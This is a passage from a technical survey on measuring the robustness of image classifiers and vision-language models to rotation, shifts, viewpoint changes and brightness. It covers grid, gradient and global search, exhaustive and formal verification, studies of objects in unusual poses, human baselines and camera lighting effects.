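Engstrom and colleagues first posted the founding experiment on worst-case rotation in 2017. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10 percent of the image's width, which is 24 pixels for their ImageNet pictures. Their grid combined 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, giving 775 settings per image. A grid search tries every setting for each image and keeps the one on which the model does worst, so its result is the robust accuracy over the grid.

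They compared grid search with two cheaper methods. The worst-of-10 method tries ten random settings and keeps the worst. Gradient search uses the loss, a number that rises as the model's score for the correct class falls. It starts at a random setting, calculates which small change in angle and position would raise the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction and repeats this 200 times. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks, in percent:

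| Images tested | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 99.31 | 92.62 | 75.96 |
| One random setting per image | 94.23 | 60.93 | 63.39 |
| Setting found by gradient search | 79.84 | 62.69 | 63.12 |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.32 | 20.13 | 47.83 |
| Worst of all 775 settings | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 |

The ImageNet network correctly classified about 76 percent of the original images and 63 percent of randomly changed copies, but only 31 percent of images remained correctly classified across all 775 settings. For 59 percent of the photographs that it classified correctly at first, at least one setting in the grid caused an error. Rotations alone reduced its accuracy to 45 percent and shifts alone to 60 percent.

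Training against adversarial noise did not solve the problem. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached 6.02 percent accuracy on the full grid, slightly better than the ordinary network. On MNIST, the noise-trained network reached 1.20 percent, far below the ordinary network's 26.02 percent.

#### Why ten random tries work well

Most images in the experiment failed at only a small number of settings, but a significant fraction failed at 20 percent or more of them. If a share p of an image's settings fails, the chance that k random tries include at least one failure is:

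1 − (1 − p)^k

If an image fails at 20 percent of settings, ten random tries will find a failure 89 percent of the time. If it fails at 1 percent of settings, ten tries will find a failure only 10 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of finding one would take about 300 tries. Ten random tries are therefore a quick way to show that a model has a problem, but finding no failures in them is weak evidence that it has none.

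Many images are misclassified at only a few settings, so a majority vote can correct some of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues had the ImageNet network classify several slightly rotated and shifted versions of each input and output the most common label. Its accuracy on the grid rose from 31.42 to 40.21 percent, while its accuracy on the originals fell from 75.96 to 73.19 percent. But on MNIST, the vote lowered accuracy on the grid from 26.02 to 18.80 percent.

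#### Why gradient search does badly

On ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search did about as much damage as one random setting, and on CIFAR-10 it did slightly less. This surprised researchers because gradient search is the standard, reliable way to find adversarial noise.

To see why gradient search can miss the worst setting, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images. The plots had many separate peaks, most of them low. Gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if a much higher one lies a few degrees away. Earlier work on adversarial noise had found that the different peaks reach similar heights, so stopping at the nearest one gives a loss close to that at the others. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that low peaks are a serious obstacle here because the search can vary only three numbers. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large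 flat areas, where there is no slope for the search to follow.

Gradient search also requires access to the network's weights, while the other two methods need only its predictions. A tester who used a standard gradient attack on the ImageNet network would report a worst-case accuracy of 63 percent, twice the figure from the grid.

### Global search on an aircraft camera

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, compared gradient, random and global search on a system for landing aircraft. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position. The system is not a classifier, but the calculated position should also stay the same when the camera rolls about its line of sight. They tested 100 images and counted an error of more than 1,000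 metres as a failure.

The rotation ranges were based on flight conditions. Tilts of up to 5 degrees represent ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence, and tilts of 10 to 15 degrees represent heavy turbulence and tight manoeuvres. The ranges stopped at 30 degrees because airliners rarely bank further in normal operation.

The global search used a program called GeoRobust. It works as follows:

1. Divide the range into intervals, or into rectangles if two values vary, and test the centre of each.
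2. Select the parts that could still contain the worst setting, judging by the result at the centre and the size of the part. A large part with a moderate result can qualify as well as a small part with a bad one.
3. Divide the selected parts, test the new centres and repeat.

Global search does not get stuck at a low local maximum, because it keeps returning to large unexplored parts of the search space. It found the most failures in every rotation range. Gradient search did no better than random search on rotation, and it did worse when contrast varied too. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original, the median error found by gradient search levelled off at around 500 metres, while global search passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per image.

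For rotations of up to 15 degrees, GeoRobust reduced the candidate area for the worst setting by over 80 percent within ten rounds. Theau and Ducoffe suggest concentrating slower, exact methods on the remaining area. However, the search's mathematical guarantee holds only as the number of rounds grows without limit, and only if the error never jumps. The error can jump when the network switches from one possible runway to another, so Theau and Ducoffe excluded shifts.

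The study also shows the danger of treating an unsuccessful search as proof. Theau and Ducoffe call a 45-degree tilt limit the boundary of "guaranteed robustness" if a search reaches it without making 90 percent of images fail. Gradient search reached that limit at most distances from the runway. Global search made 90 percent of images fail at about 15 degrees for those taken close to the runway and about 30 degrees for most of the others. If they had run only gradient search, the system would have appeared safe at angles where 90 percent of images failed.

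When only one variable changes, such as the rotation angle, a tester rarely needs a global search program. Testing rotations from -30 to 30 degrees in steps of 0.1 degrees requires 601 predictions per image, which most classifiers can make in seconds. Global search becomes worthwhile when two or more variables change together or each prediction is slow.

### Why scores from different grids are not comparable

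Adding settings to a grid can lower robust accuracy sharply. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of failing at each setting, independently of the others. The share of images with no failures across n settings is then 0.99^n. This is 73 percent with 31 settings and 0.04 percent with 775, although the model's failure rate at each setting is the same in both tests.

Real failures are correlated, so scores fall more slowly than they would if failures were independent. The ImageNet network in the 2017 experiment was right at 63 percent of random settings. When each image was tested at ten random settings, the network was right at all ten for 48 percent of images, because its failures were concentrated in certain images. If the failures had been spread evenly and independently over all images, that figure would have been only about 1 percent. The amount of correlation differs between models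 and between transformation families, so no formula can convert a score on 31 settings into a score on 775.

Two grids can give different results even if they have the same number of settings. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested shifts on two grids of 169 settings each. One moved the image by whole pixels, up to 6 in each direction, and the other by half pixels, up to 3. Pixels pushed off one edge came back at the opposite edge. These are the results for three versions of a small ImageNet network, in percent:

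| Network | Original images | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.4 | 50.9 | 52.9 |
| Designed for whole-pixel shifts | 68.4 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Designed for shifts of any size | 70.5 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

The network designed for whole-pixel shifts looks perfectly invariant on the whole-pixel grid because its design guarantees the same output for every setting there. The half-pixel grid reveals a weakness but probably underestimates it, because any two half-pixel settings that differ by whole pixels produce the same output from this network. The 169 settings therefore amount to only four different tests. Michaeli and Soudry expect the network's accuracy to fall further under arbitrary fractions of a pixel.

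A tester can check whether a grid is fine enough by halving the step several times. Suppose the office-building app's classifier has a robust accuracy of 88 percent with 31 angles, 85 percent with 61, 84 percent with 121 and 84 percent with 241. The leveling off suggests that few failures remain undiscovered. If the score were still falling, it would give only an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

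### The smallest change that flips the prediction

In Manitest, Fawzi and Frossard look for the smallest change that alters the prediction for each image, rather than counting failures within a fixed range. They average the size of this change over many images, and a higher average means greater invariance.

The size of a rotation could be its angle, but a tester who combines changes needs a common scale, because 5 degrees of rotation and 2 pixels of shift are not directly comparable. The pixel difference between the original and the changed image is a poor scale. Once a white bar on a black background has moved just past its old position, moving it farther across the image does not increase the pixel difference.

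Fawzi and Frossard therefore measure the path between the two images. They imagine the original turning and shifting gradually into the changed copy, and add up the small pixel differences along the way. The distance d is the total for the shortest such path. If I is the original image and ‖I‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, then:

score = d / ‖I‖, for the nearest changed copy with a different prediction

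To find that copy, the method tries a grid of settings in order of their distance from the unchanged image, nearest first. It runs the classifier at each setting and stops as soon as the prediction changes.

On MNIST, a convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7 percent and a classifier with fixed filters had 0.8 percent. The slightly less accurate fixed-filter classifier was more invariant to shifts, with an invariance score of 2.1 compared with 1.7 for the network. The network was more invariant to combined rotation and resizing, with a score of 1.9 compared with 1.8. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network reduced the error rate only from 25.0 to 22.7 percent but greatly increased the invariance score.

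The main advantage of this measure is that nobody has to choose the outer limit of the range, and adding settings far from zero does not lower the score. The score still depends on the grid spacing. Fawzi and Frossard used rotation steps of 9 degrees, so their search could miss a prediction that changed at 4 degrees and changed back at 6. The score also does not reflect anything beyond the first change, so an image that fails only at 6 degrees gets the same score as one that fails at every angle from 6 degrees up.

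In a rotation test, the smallest failing angle is easier to understand. A developer might report that its median was 14 degrees and that 40 percent of images had no failure up to 30 degrees. This is a useful addition to the accuracy at each angle, which a reader can compare directly with the tilt of a real camera.

### Testing every distinct image

Rotating an image by every angle in a range can produce a finite number of different images, even though the range contains infinitely many angles. If the software moves each pixel to the nearest position on the grid, a tiny change in angle usually moves no pixel to a new position, so the image stays the same. Pei and colleagues used this fact in a program called VeriVis.

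For example, when a 3 by 3 pixel image rotates, each pixel beside the centre stays in place until 30 degrees, then jumps to a corner, and jumps again at 60 degrees. The corner pixels jump at about 24.3 and 65.7 degrees. Rotations from 0 to 90 degrees therefore produce only five different arrangements of pixels, so five predictions are enough to test every angle in that range.

VeriVis does the same calculation for full-size images. It follows the circular path of each pixel, records every angle at which the pixel would jump to a new position, sorts these angles and runs the classifier once for each resulting image. Between -2 and 2 degrees, there are at most 95,496 such angles for an image 224 pixels wide and 225,552 for one 299 pixels wide. If the classifier gives the same answer for every resulting image, the tester has proved that the classifier is invariant over the whole range for that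 photograph. The method works for any classifier, including online services that do not reveal their weights.

The results suggest that classifiers fail at many angles even when the rotation is small. Pei and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers on ten photographs each. For rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction, the prediction differed from the original at roughly 5 to 27 percent of the angles, depending on the classifier. An ordinary test with steps of 2 degrees would have tried only -2 and 2 degrees in this range and missed any failures in between. Ten photographs are too few to rank the classifiers.

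Checking VGG-19, a large convolutional network, on one photograph took about 12 minutes using a laptop with a graphics processor. A range of -30 to 30 degrees would take around three hours per photograph, because the number of angles grows with the range. The count assumes each pixel moves to the nearest position. With bilinear interpolation, pixel values change gradually with the angle, so there are many more distinct images.

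Brightness is far easier to check. If the change adds a whole number between -100 and 100 to every stored value, there are only 200 changed images, and VGG-19 classified them in 5 seconds. Pei and colleagues found up to 64.8 times more failures by checking every change than by gradient search. That figure exaggerates the difference for most purposes, because a tester usually needs to know only whether an image has any failure. A single failure found by gradient search is enough to show that it does, but ruling out failures requires the complete check.

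### Passing bounds through a network

When there are too many distinct images to test, a mathematical proof, called formal verification, can sometimes cover a continuous range of settings. The tester calculates the lowest and highest value each pixel can take within the range, and a program called a verifier uses these limits to calculate limits on the outputs of each layer of the network. If the final limits guarantee that the correct class scores highest, no setting in the range can change the prediction.

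The limits usually allow more images than the change can produce. Suppose an edge passes over two neighbouring pixels as the picture turns, so that one pixel rises from 40 to 200 while the other falls from 200 to 40. The simplest limits only restrict each pixel to between 40 and 200, so they allow an image in which both are 200, which no rotation produces. If the network misclassifies that image, the proof fails, even if the network classifies every rotated copy correctly. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) notes that passing limits through image transformations often gives loose or uninformative results.

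Durand and colleagues reduce the problem by making the limits depend on the angle:

1. They calculate a pixel's value at a number of angles in the range.
2. They fit straight lines below and above these values, with two line segments on each side.
3. They calculate how fast the value can change, and from this how far it might cross a line between two of the calculated angles. If a pixel is 100 at one angle and 101 at another 0.1 degrees away, and can change by at most 30 per degree, it cannot exceed 102 in between.
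4. They move the lines outwards by the largest possible crossing, so that the limits hold for every angle, and pass the result to the verifier.

Since all the lines refer to the same angle, they rule out many impossible images, such as the one in which both pixels are 200. Some remain because the true values follow curves. On a laptop, the calculation averaged 99 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for a rotation range of 5 degrees and 531 seconds for 20 degrees. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster and more precise method that runs on graphics processors and covers rotation, resizing, shearing and shifts.

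Durand and colleagues applied their method to networks from a verification competition, with 100 images per dataset. For image rotations from 0 to 5 degrees, they proved that the prediction stayed correct for 61 percent of MNIST images, 69 percent of CIFAR-10 images and none of a set of traffic signs. They also tested yaw, in which the camera turns sideways. These are the shares of MNIST images with a proof, for ranges that start at zero:

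| Largest yaw angle | 1 degree | 2 degrees | 3 degrees | 4 degrees | 5 degrees | 10 degrees or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

Finally, they tested a network that detects whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot choose between landing and going around. They obtained a proof for 16 percent of images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1 percent when it turned by up to 1 degree. Nobody had trained this network for robustness.

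#### An exact proof for brightness

Adding the same amount to every pixel is simpler to verify than rotation, because each pixel value changes linearly with the amount added and the limits need not include combinations of pixel values that no brightness change could produce. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of change in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, using a prototype from the aircraft manufacturer Airbus. The network sorts 32-by-32-pixel grey images into aircraft, vehicles, people and images without an object. To represent brightness, they gave the network an extra input, which it adds to every pixel.

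Of 1,145 correctly classified images, the verifier finished the brightness analysis in time for 1,097. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, it proved that the prediction stayed correct for brightness changes of up to 0.1 in either direction for 1,073 images (98 percent), and for changes of up to 0.5 for 958 images (87 percent). For all the remaining images, it found a brightness change that made the network misclassify them.

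Elboher and colleagues did not need a separate calculation for every range. A wider range contains every setting of a narrower one, so a proof for changes of up to 0.5 also covers changes of up to 0.1, and a failure within 0.1 is also a failure within 0.5. This holds even if the failures are scattered. In their tests of brightness combined with noise, they could deduce 59 percent of the results this way.

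The brightness formula does not include clipping, so a white pixel brightened by 0.5 gets a value of 1.5. Some failures at the larger settings may therefore involve images that no camera would produce. For photographs with 256 possible values per pixel, trying every whole-number change is faster and includes clipping.

### The difference between "not verified" and "fails"

A verification attempt can end in several ways, and only one of them establishes that the model fails:

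| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Proof | No setting in the range changes the prediction for this image. |
| Failing setting, confirmed by running the classifier | The model fails at that setting. |
| Failing image that satisfies the limits, but no matching setting | Undecided. The limits may be too loose. |
| No answer within the time limit | Undecided. |

Elboher and colleagues also tested noise that could change each pixel by up to 0.05. They proved that no failure exists within this range for 235 of the 1,097 images (21 percent) and found a failure for 325. The other 537 remained undecided, many because single calculations exceeded the limit of about six hours. The study established failures for 30 percent of the images, not for all of the 79 percent it did not verify.

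Similarly, a verified share of 25 percent at 5 degrees of yaw means only that at least 25 percent of the images are safe. It doesn't establish Durand and colleagues' claim that their networks are highly vulnerable. The share of zero at 10 degrees may partly reflect looser limits, since pixel values depart further from straight lines over a wider range of angles. On the traffic signs, 178 of the calculations ran out of time. To show that a network fails, the tester has to find an angle, make the image and run the classifier on it.

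Search and proof therefore complement each other. Suppose the app's developer checks 100 photographs over rotations from 0 to 5 degrees, obtains a proof for 61 and finds a failure for 12 with a fine grid. The classifier is stable on at least 61 and at most 88 of them, and 27 are undecided. The developer can often reduce that number by dividing the range into ten half-degree parts, because the limits are tighter over a shorter range. Proofs for all ten parts cover the whole range, and any part without a proof is a good place to continue the search.

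## Rotating a picture compared with turning the object

A rotated photograph shows the same surfaces as the original. If the user of the office-building app walks around a table instead of tilting the phone, a mug's far side comes into view, its outline changes and its handle may disappear. A classifier can give consistent answers when the user tilts the phone and still fail when the user walks around the table.

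### What one photograph can supply

Suppose a point lies X to the right of the camera's line of sight, Y above it and at a distance Z from the camera. It appears in the picture at x = fX/Z and y = fY/Z, where f depends on the lens. Tilting the camera sideways about its line of sight changes X and Y but not Z. Every point in the picture therefore moves according to the ordinary rotation formula, and software can compute the tilted picture from the level one.

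Now turn the object by an angle φ about a vertical axis through its middle. If a point lies a distance z behind that axis, its new horizontal position is:

X′ = X cos φ + z sin φ

The result depends on z, which a photograph doesn't record. A logo on the front of a mug, 4 cm nearer the camera than the axis, moves 2 cm sideways when the mug turns by 30 degrees. The same logo in the middle of a flat poster could look identical in the first photograph, but it stays where it is when the poster turns, because its z is zero.

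Turning an object also brings new surface into view. From a distance, a camera sees 180 degrees of a round mug's wall. After the mug turns 30 degrees, a sixth of the visible wall is surface that was hidden in the first photograph, and after 90 degrees, half is. The shading changes too, because the lamp stays in place while the mug turns.

Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*. Their method produces several altered versions of an image and gives the classifier the most typical-looking one. It can guarantee invariance only for changes that software can reverse, such as image rotation. A change of viewpoint is not reversible, so they use programs that generate a plausible new view, including a guess at hidden parts such as the back of a mug. This works approximately and only in easier cases.

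Two changes of view are exceptions because they reveal no new surfaces. One is turning the camera on the spot, so Durand and colleagues could simulate yaw with a formula. The other is viewing a flat object from an angle. A door number seen from 60 degrees to one side looks about half as wide, and software can produce that view from a single straight-on photograph.

### Three kinds of rotation

Papers use "rotation" for three different changes:

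| Kind | What turns | Example | Can software make it from one photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image rotation | The whole picture, background included | A tilted phone | Yes, apart from the corners |
| In-plane object rotation | The object, about the camera's line of sight, against an upright background | A chair that has fallen on its side, seen from the front | Partly. The software has to cut out the chair and fill the gap behind it, and the shading will be wrong. |
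| Out-of-plane rotation | The object, about any other axis | A chair seen from behind or from below | No |

*Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) uses the first two kinds. It rotates whole photographs in 1-degree steps, and it rotates objects such as a koala or a vase in front of a fixed background.

Many real turns fall between the second and third kinds. *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021) measures how flat a turn is by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the axis of rotation and the camera's line of sight. This value is 1 for a flat rotation and 0 for an object on a turntable seen from the side.

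### Seventeen objects in unusual poses

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested all three kinds. They used detailed computer models of 17 objects, including a jeep, a cannon, a park bench and a hammerhead shark, each belonging to an ImageNet class. They turned every object about three axes in 2-degree steps and placed it on two natural backgrounds and one grey one, which made 27,540 images. The 1,683 images within 10 degrees of upright served as the comparison. They included only objects for which ResNet-50 classified more than 90 percent of the near-upright images correctly.

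All 38 networks were less accurate on the unusual poses, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and averaging 29.5. Whether a network was convolutional or a transformer made little difference, and the amount of training data mattered more. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop. A much smaller network trained in the same way on the same images did no better than many networks trained on less data, so network size mattered as well.

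A person might also make some of these errors. A jeep seen from below could be almost any car, and a hammerhead shark with its head hidden looks like other sharks. Other errors were harder to excuse, such as labeling a tank as a shield or a cannon as a harp.

The 29.5-point figure applies only to objects that are upside down or standing on end, because Abbas and Deny chose axes that produce unusual poses. They did not turn a truck about its vertical axis, which would only have shown its ordinary sides. The test also used only one model of each object, so a different set of 17 objects could give a noticeably different average.

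#### What training on rotated images achieved

The Noisy Student networks were trained with image rotation as augmentation. They were very robust when Abbas and Deny rotated the whole picture, but less so when only the object turned, whether in the image plane or out of it. Someone who ran only the first test would have overestimated how well the networks recognise a toppled object.

For most of the 38 networks, however, out-of-plane rotation was only slightly harder than in-plane object rotation. Unfamiliar orientation, rather than hidden surfaces, was therefore their main difficulty, and it was enough to cause most of the errors even when the same side of the object still faced the camera.

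Cooper and colleagues examined more directly what a network learns from images of objects turning. They trained networks to tell 50 objects apart, such as 50 different aeroplanes. The training images showed some objects from every side and the others only from a narrow range of views. The networks then had to recognise this second group from new directions. As the number of objects shown from every side rose from 10 to 40, accuracy improved, but mainly for views that were flat rotations of familiar ones.

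The networks also recognised objects after small turns away from a familiar view, and from views with a similar outline, such as an aeroplane from above and from below. A formula based on these three factors predicted which directions the networks would recognise objects from, with a correlation above 0.8 in every experiment. Four network designs showed the same pattern. Success with flat rotation is therefore poor evidence of success with other turns, even for a network that has seen many similar objects from all sides.

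#### The effect of the background

Rotating the whole image turns the background along with the object, while rotating the object in the image plane leaves the background upright. The object looks the same in both cases, so comparing them shows the effect of the background. The weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, but the best ones, including Noisy Student, did better when it turned with the object.

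Abbas and Deny suggest that the weaker networks use the background as a clue and recognise it better when it is upright, while a mismatch between background and object misleads the best networks. Two further tests support this. Turning only the background lowered the weaker networks' accuracy, and replacing the natural backgrounds with grey raised accuracy only for the best networks.

The two tests can favour different models. Rotating the whole image removes the upright background that a weak network relies on, while rotating only the object in-plane creates a mismatch with the background that lowers a strong network's accuracy. Image rotation is the better test if the main risk is a tilted camera, and object rotation is better if the risk is a fallen object, such as a chair.

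### Real objects filmed from many sides

Accuracy fell much less on photographs of real objects. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a set of videos made by people walking around everyday objects. They compared these with photographs of the same ten categories from ImageNetV2, a newer test set in which most objects appear in their usual position. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower on CO3D, and four networks trained on very large collections did almost equally well on both. Accuracy fell 10.4 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, without any deliberate change of viewpoint.

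Abbas and Deny point out that people who walk around an object may not film it from every unusual direction. A chair in such a video normally stands on its legs. The two collections also differ in their cameras, rooms and individual objects, so the effect of viewpoint may be larger or smaller than the 5.2 points.

The two results are compatible if ordinary views from the side or back cause few errors and overturned objects cause many. For chairs in an office, the app's developer can expect something closer to the smaller figure. The larger figure is more relevant to someone building a system to detect overturned vehicles.

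Difficult views also affect newer models. Singhal and colleagues ranked views of 3D objects by difficulty and found that the accuracy of a version of CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and their captions, fell steeply towards the hardest views, though some fall is inevitable in such a ranking. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares how well models mark the outlines of objects as the camera moves further from the reference views. CLIP and the DINO family, including DINOv3, held up best, while SigLIP2 and TIPS became much worse at extreme angles. Models that perform similarly on front views can therefore perform differently when the viewpoint changes.

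### How people compare

A person may also fail to recognise an object from an odd angle, so a fair test needs a human baseline. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, made 147 images from computer models of 51 objects, without backgrounds. They used Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 to select the poses:

- 51 images showed the objects upright.
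- 51 showed a turned object that the network recognised.
- 45 showed a turned object that it got wrong. For the other six objects, it had recognised all 180 random poses.

The 24 participants chose between the correct name and a wrong one that the network had ranked highly. Half of them saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by flickering noise that interrupted further processing. They then repeated the task without a time limit and took about two seconds per image. Nobody saw the same object in two poses. Five other vision networks and seven vision-language models did the same task, in which guessing gives 50 percent:

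| Viewer | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The choice of images put the networks at a disadvantage, because a similar network, EfficientNet, had misclassified nearly half of the turned ones. On the turned images that EfficientNet had recognised, the five networks averaged 80.0 percent and people were almost perfect. People are therefore better than the networks at recognising turned objects, but 67.1 percent underestimates the networks' accuracy on random poses.

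Gemini's result shows that not every model had the gap, even in 2024. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have compared the image with both names before answering, as people can, or that its training data may have been different, but they could not tell which.

People did much better without a time limit, so a tester who uses human performance to set the range for turned objects should avoid short time limits, such as the 200 milliseconds that Hu and colleagues used.

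Training on several views of each scene may close more of the gap than training on rotated pictures. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, found that models trained this way matched human accuracy in judging 3D shapes, without training on the task itself. The models' responses also predicted which items people found hard and how long people took to answer. The result does not show that a classifier built on such a model would match people too, because naming an object is a different task from judging its shape.

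### Vision-language models and two kinds of question

Tests of vision-language models often mix questions like "What is this?", which should get the same answer at every angle, with questions like "How far has this turned?", whose answer should change with the angle. The first kind tests invariance, and a model can be excellent at it but poor at the second kind.

#### Questions whose answer should stay the same

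*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* tests whether six models can name the object in pictures turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, choosing from seven names. All six scored 100 percent on photographs and at least 94.5 percent on sketches. But the upright original appeared next to the turned copy, so the models could have named the object from the original alone. The scores therefore overstate the evidence for invariance.

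The same paper also tests whether models can tell if rotating the first picture would give the second. On photographs, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7 percent. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" to almost every pair and scored 50.3 percent, no better than guessing. It may still be able to name the object even though it failed to recognise the rotation.

Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Relations Break*, asked about relations between objects, such as who is holding what, and turned the pictures by 90 degrees. These are accuracies on yes-or-no questions from three collections:

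| Collection | GPT-5.1, upright | GPT-5.1, turned | Gemini 2.5 Pro, upright | Gemini 2.5 Pro, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot | 76.6% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 71.7% |
| R-Bench | 80.2% | 78.5% | 76.0% | 48.9% |
| MMRel | 89.8% | 58.8% | 90.9% | 53.3% |

Whether all of these answers should stay the same is debatable. If a lamp stands above a table, a quarter turn puts it beside the table in the picture. Shin and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that people mentally turn the picture back. A model that describes the picture as it appears would still lose points, so the drops on spatial questions are an upper limit on the real failures. Questions about actions are a better test because their answers don't depend on which way the picture is turned.

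DeepSeek-Janus, one of the smaller models tested, scored the same 64.66 percent on R-Bench whether the pictures were upright or turned in either direction. This may be invariance, or the model may have given the same answer to nearly every question.

Telling GPT-5.1 the angle of the rotated picture hardly helped, but turning the picture upright first almost removed the problem. With a small program that detected and corrected the orientation, GPT-5.1 scored 95.0 percent on Reefknot's multiple-choice questions about actions, compared with 95.4 percent for the original pictures. No such program can correct an out-of-plane turn, because the picture doesn't include the side of the object that faced away from the camera.

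#### Questions that ask for the angle

*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell how far a photograph has been turned, with 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees as the options. On 50 difficult photographs, GPT-5 was right 100 percent of the time at 0 degrees, 41 percent at 90, 81 percent at 180 and 59 percent at 270, while people scored at least 97 percent at every angle. Most models confused 90 and 270 degrees.

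*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) asks similar questions about out-of-plane rotation, using photographs of real products on a turntable. The test has 2,109 questions about 73 products. On average, 12 models correctly judged whether a product had turned 87.8 percent of the time. When asked whether the turn was small, medium or large, they scored 40.5 percent, little better than the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, while people scored 88.9 percent. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, reached 53.1 percent.

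When asked for exact angles, three models the researchers examined closely answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8 percent of the time, and they did so even when they were not shown the pictures. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal responses estimated the rough size of the turn better than the models' own answers, so the models contained information about the angle that they did not use in their answers.

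Neither test measures invariance. A classifier that names the product correctly from every side doesn't need to report the angle. A robot that has to grasp a mug by its handle needs both to recognize the mug from every side and to report its angle, and the tester should score these abilities separately.

### When a flat rotation test is enough

Image rotation is the right test when the camera always sees the same side of the object and only the angle within the picture varies. Microscope slides, which a technician can place at any angle, come close to this case, as do scanned documents and pictures taken straight down from an aircraft. Ông and Bökman (2026) tested networks with rotations and reflections of the image plane built into their design on aerial images in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*. Their preliminary results suggest that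 this design can improve accuracy when training images are scarce.

Even for overhead pictures, rotating the image can differ from photographing the scene from another direction. Rotating an aerial photograph also rotates the shadows, sometimes to a direction the sun never produces at that place. If the camera is not directly above a tall building, the picture shows some of its walls. Flying past on the other side would show different walls, but rotating the picture keeps the same ones in view. The test is safest for flat subjects such as fields and car parks, or for pictures taken under cloud.

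Flat rotation also matters when images may reach the model sideways. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) describes photographs whose files carry a tag that software uses to display them upright. The user sees an upright picture, but four of the five 3D models tested received it sideways through their standard loading software, and sideways pictures reduced the models' accuracy. A tester should look at the image that reaches the model, and include 90-degree turns if the tag can get lost.

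For mugs, chairs and other solid objects, the app's developer needs photographs from several sides as well as rotated copies. A practical way to get them is to put each of 50 objects on a turntable and photograph it every 15 degrees from three heights, which makes 3,600 pictures. For each angle, the developer can report accuracy and how often the prediction matches the one for the front view. As with rotated copies, the sample size for the standard error is the number of objects, 50.

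*Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) distinguishes uncommon views, such as a cushion from an odd direction, from accidental views that hide an object's structure, such as a painting seen almost edge-on. Training may help a classifier with uncommon views, but an accidental view may not contain enough information for anyone to identify the object. If people with unlimited time cannot name the object, the view is outside the label-preserving range and should not count in the test.

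## Changing pixel brightness compared with changing the light

A brightness edit, like an image rotation, alters a finished photograph. When someone dims the lamps in the office building, the phone receives less light and adjusts its settings before saving the photograph, so the new photograph differs from the old one in more than brightness. A classifier may give the same answer for every digitally darkened copy of a mug photograph and still misclassify the mug when it is photographed in a dark corridor.

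### How light becomes an image file

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, divide the process into four steps:

1. Light from the scene enters the lens.
2. The sensor converts the light into an electrical signal.
3. The camera's software processes the signal, for example by reducing noise and correcting colours.
4. The camera saves the result as an image.

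A brightness edit comes after the fourth step, so it cannot change what the sensor recorded. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (Cavey, Dolan and Stock, 2020) explains that three camera settings control how bright the recording is, and that each has a side effect. The table covers these settings and two effects of real light.

| What happens | In a new photograph | In a digitally edited copy |
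|---|---|---|
| A lamp moves | Shadows and highlights move. | They stay where they were. |
| The shutter stays open longer | Moving objects smear, and a shaking hand smears the whole picture. | The copy is as sharp as the original. |
| The lens opening, or aperture, gets wider | Objects nearer or farther than the point of focus blur. | The same parts stay in focus. |
| The camera amplifies the signal more, which is called raising the ISO | Random speckle, called noise, becomes more visible. | The noise gets lighter or darker along with the picture. |
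| A bright window overloads the sensor | The view through the window turns white. | Darkening the copy makes the window grey but does not bring back the view. |

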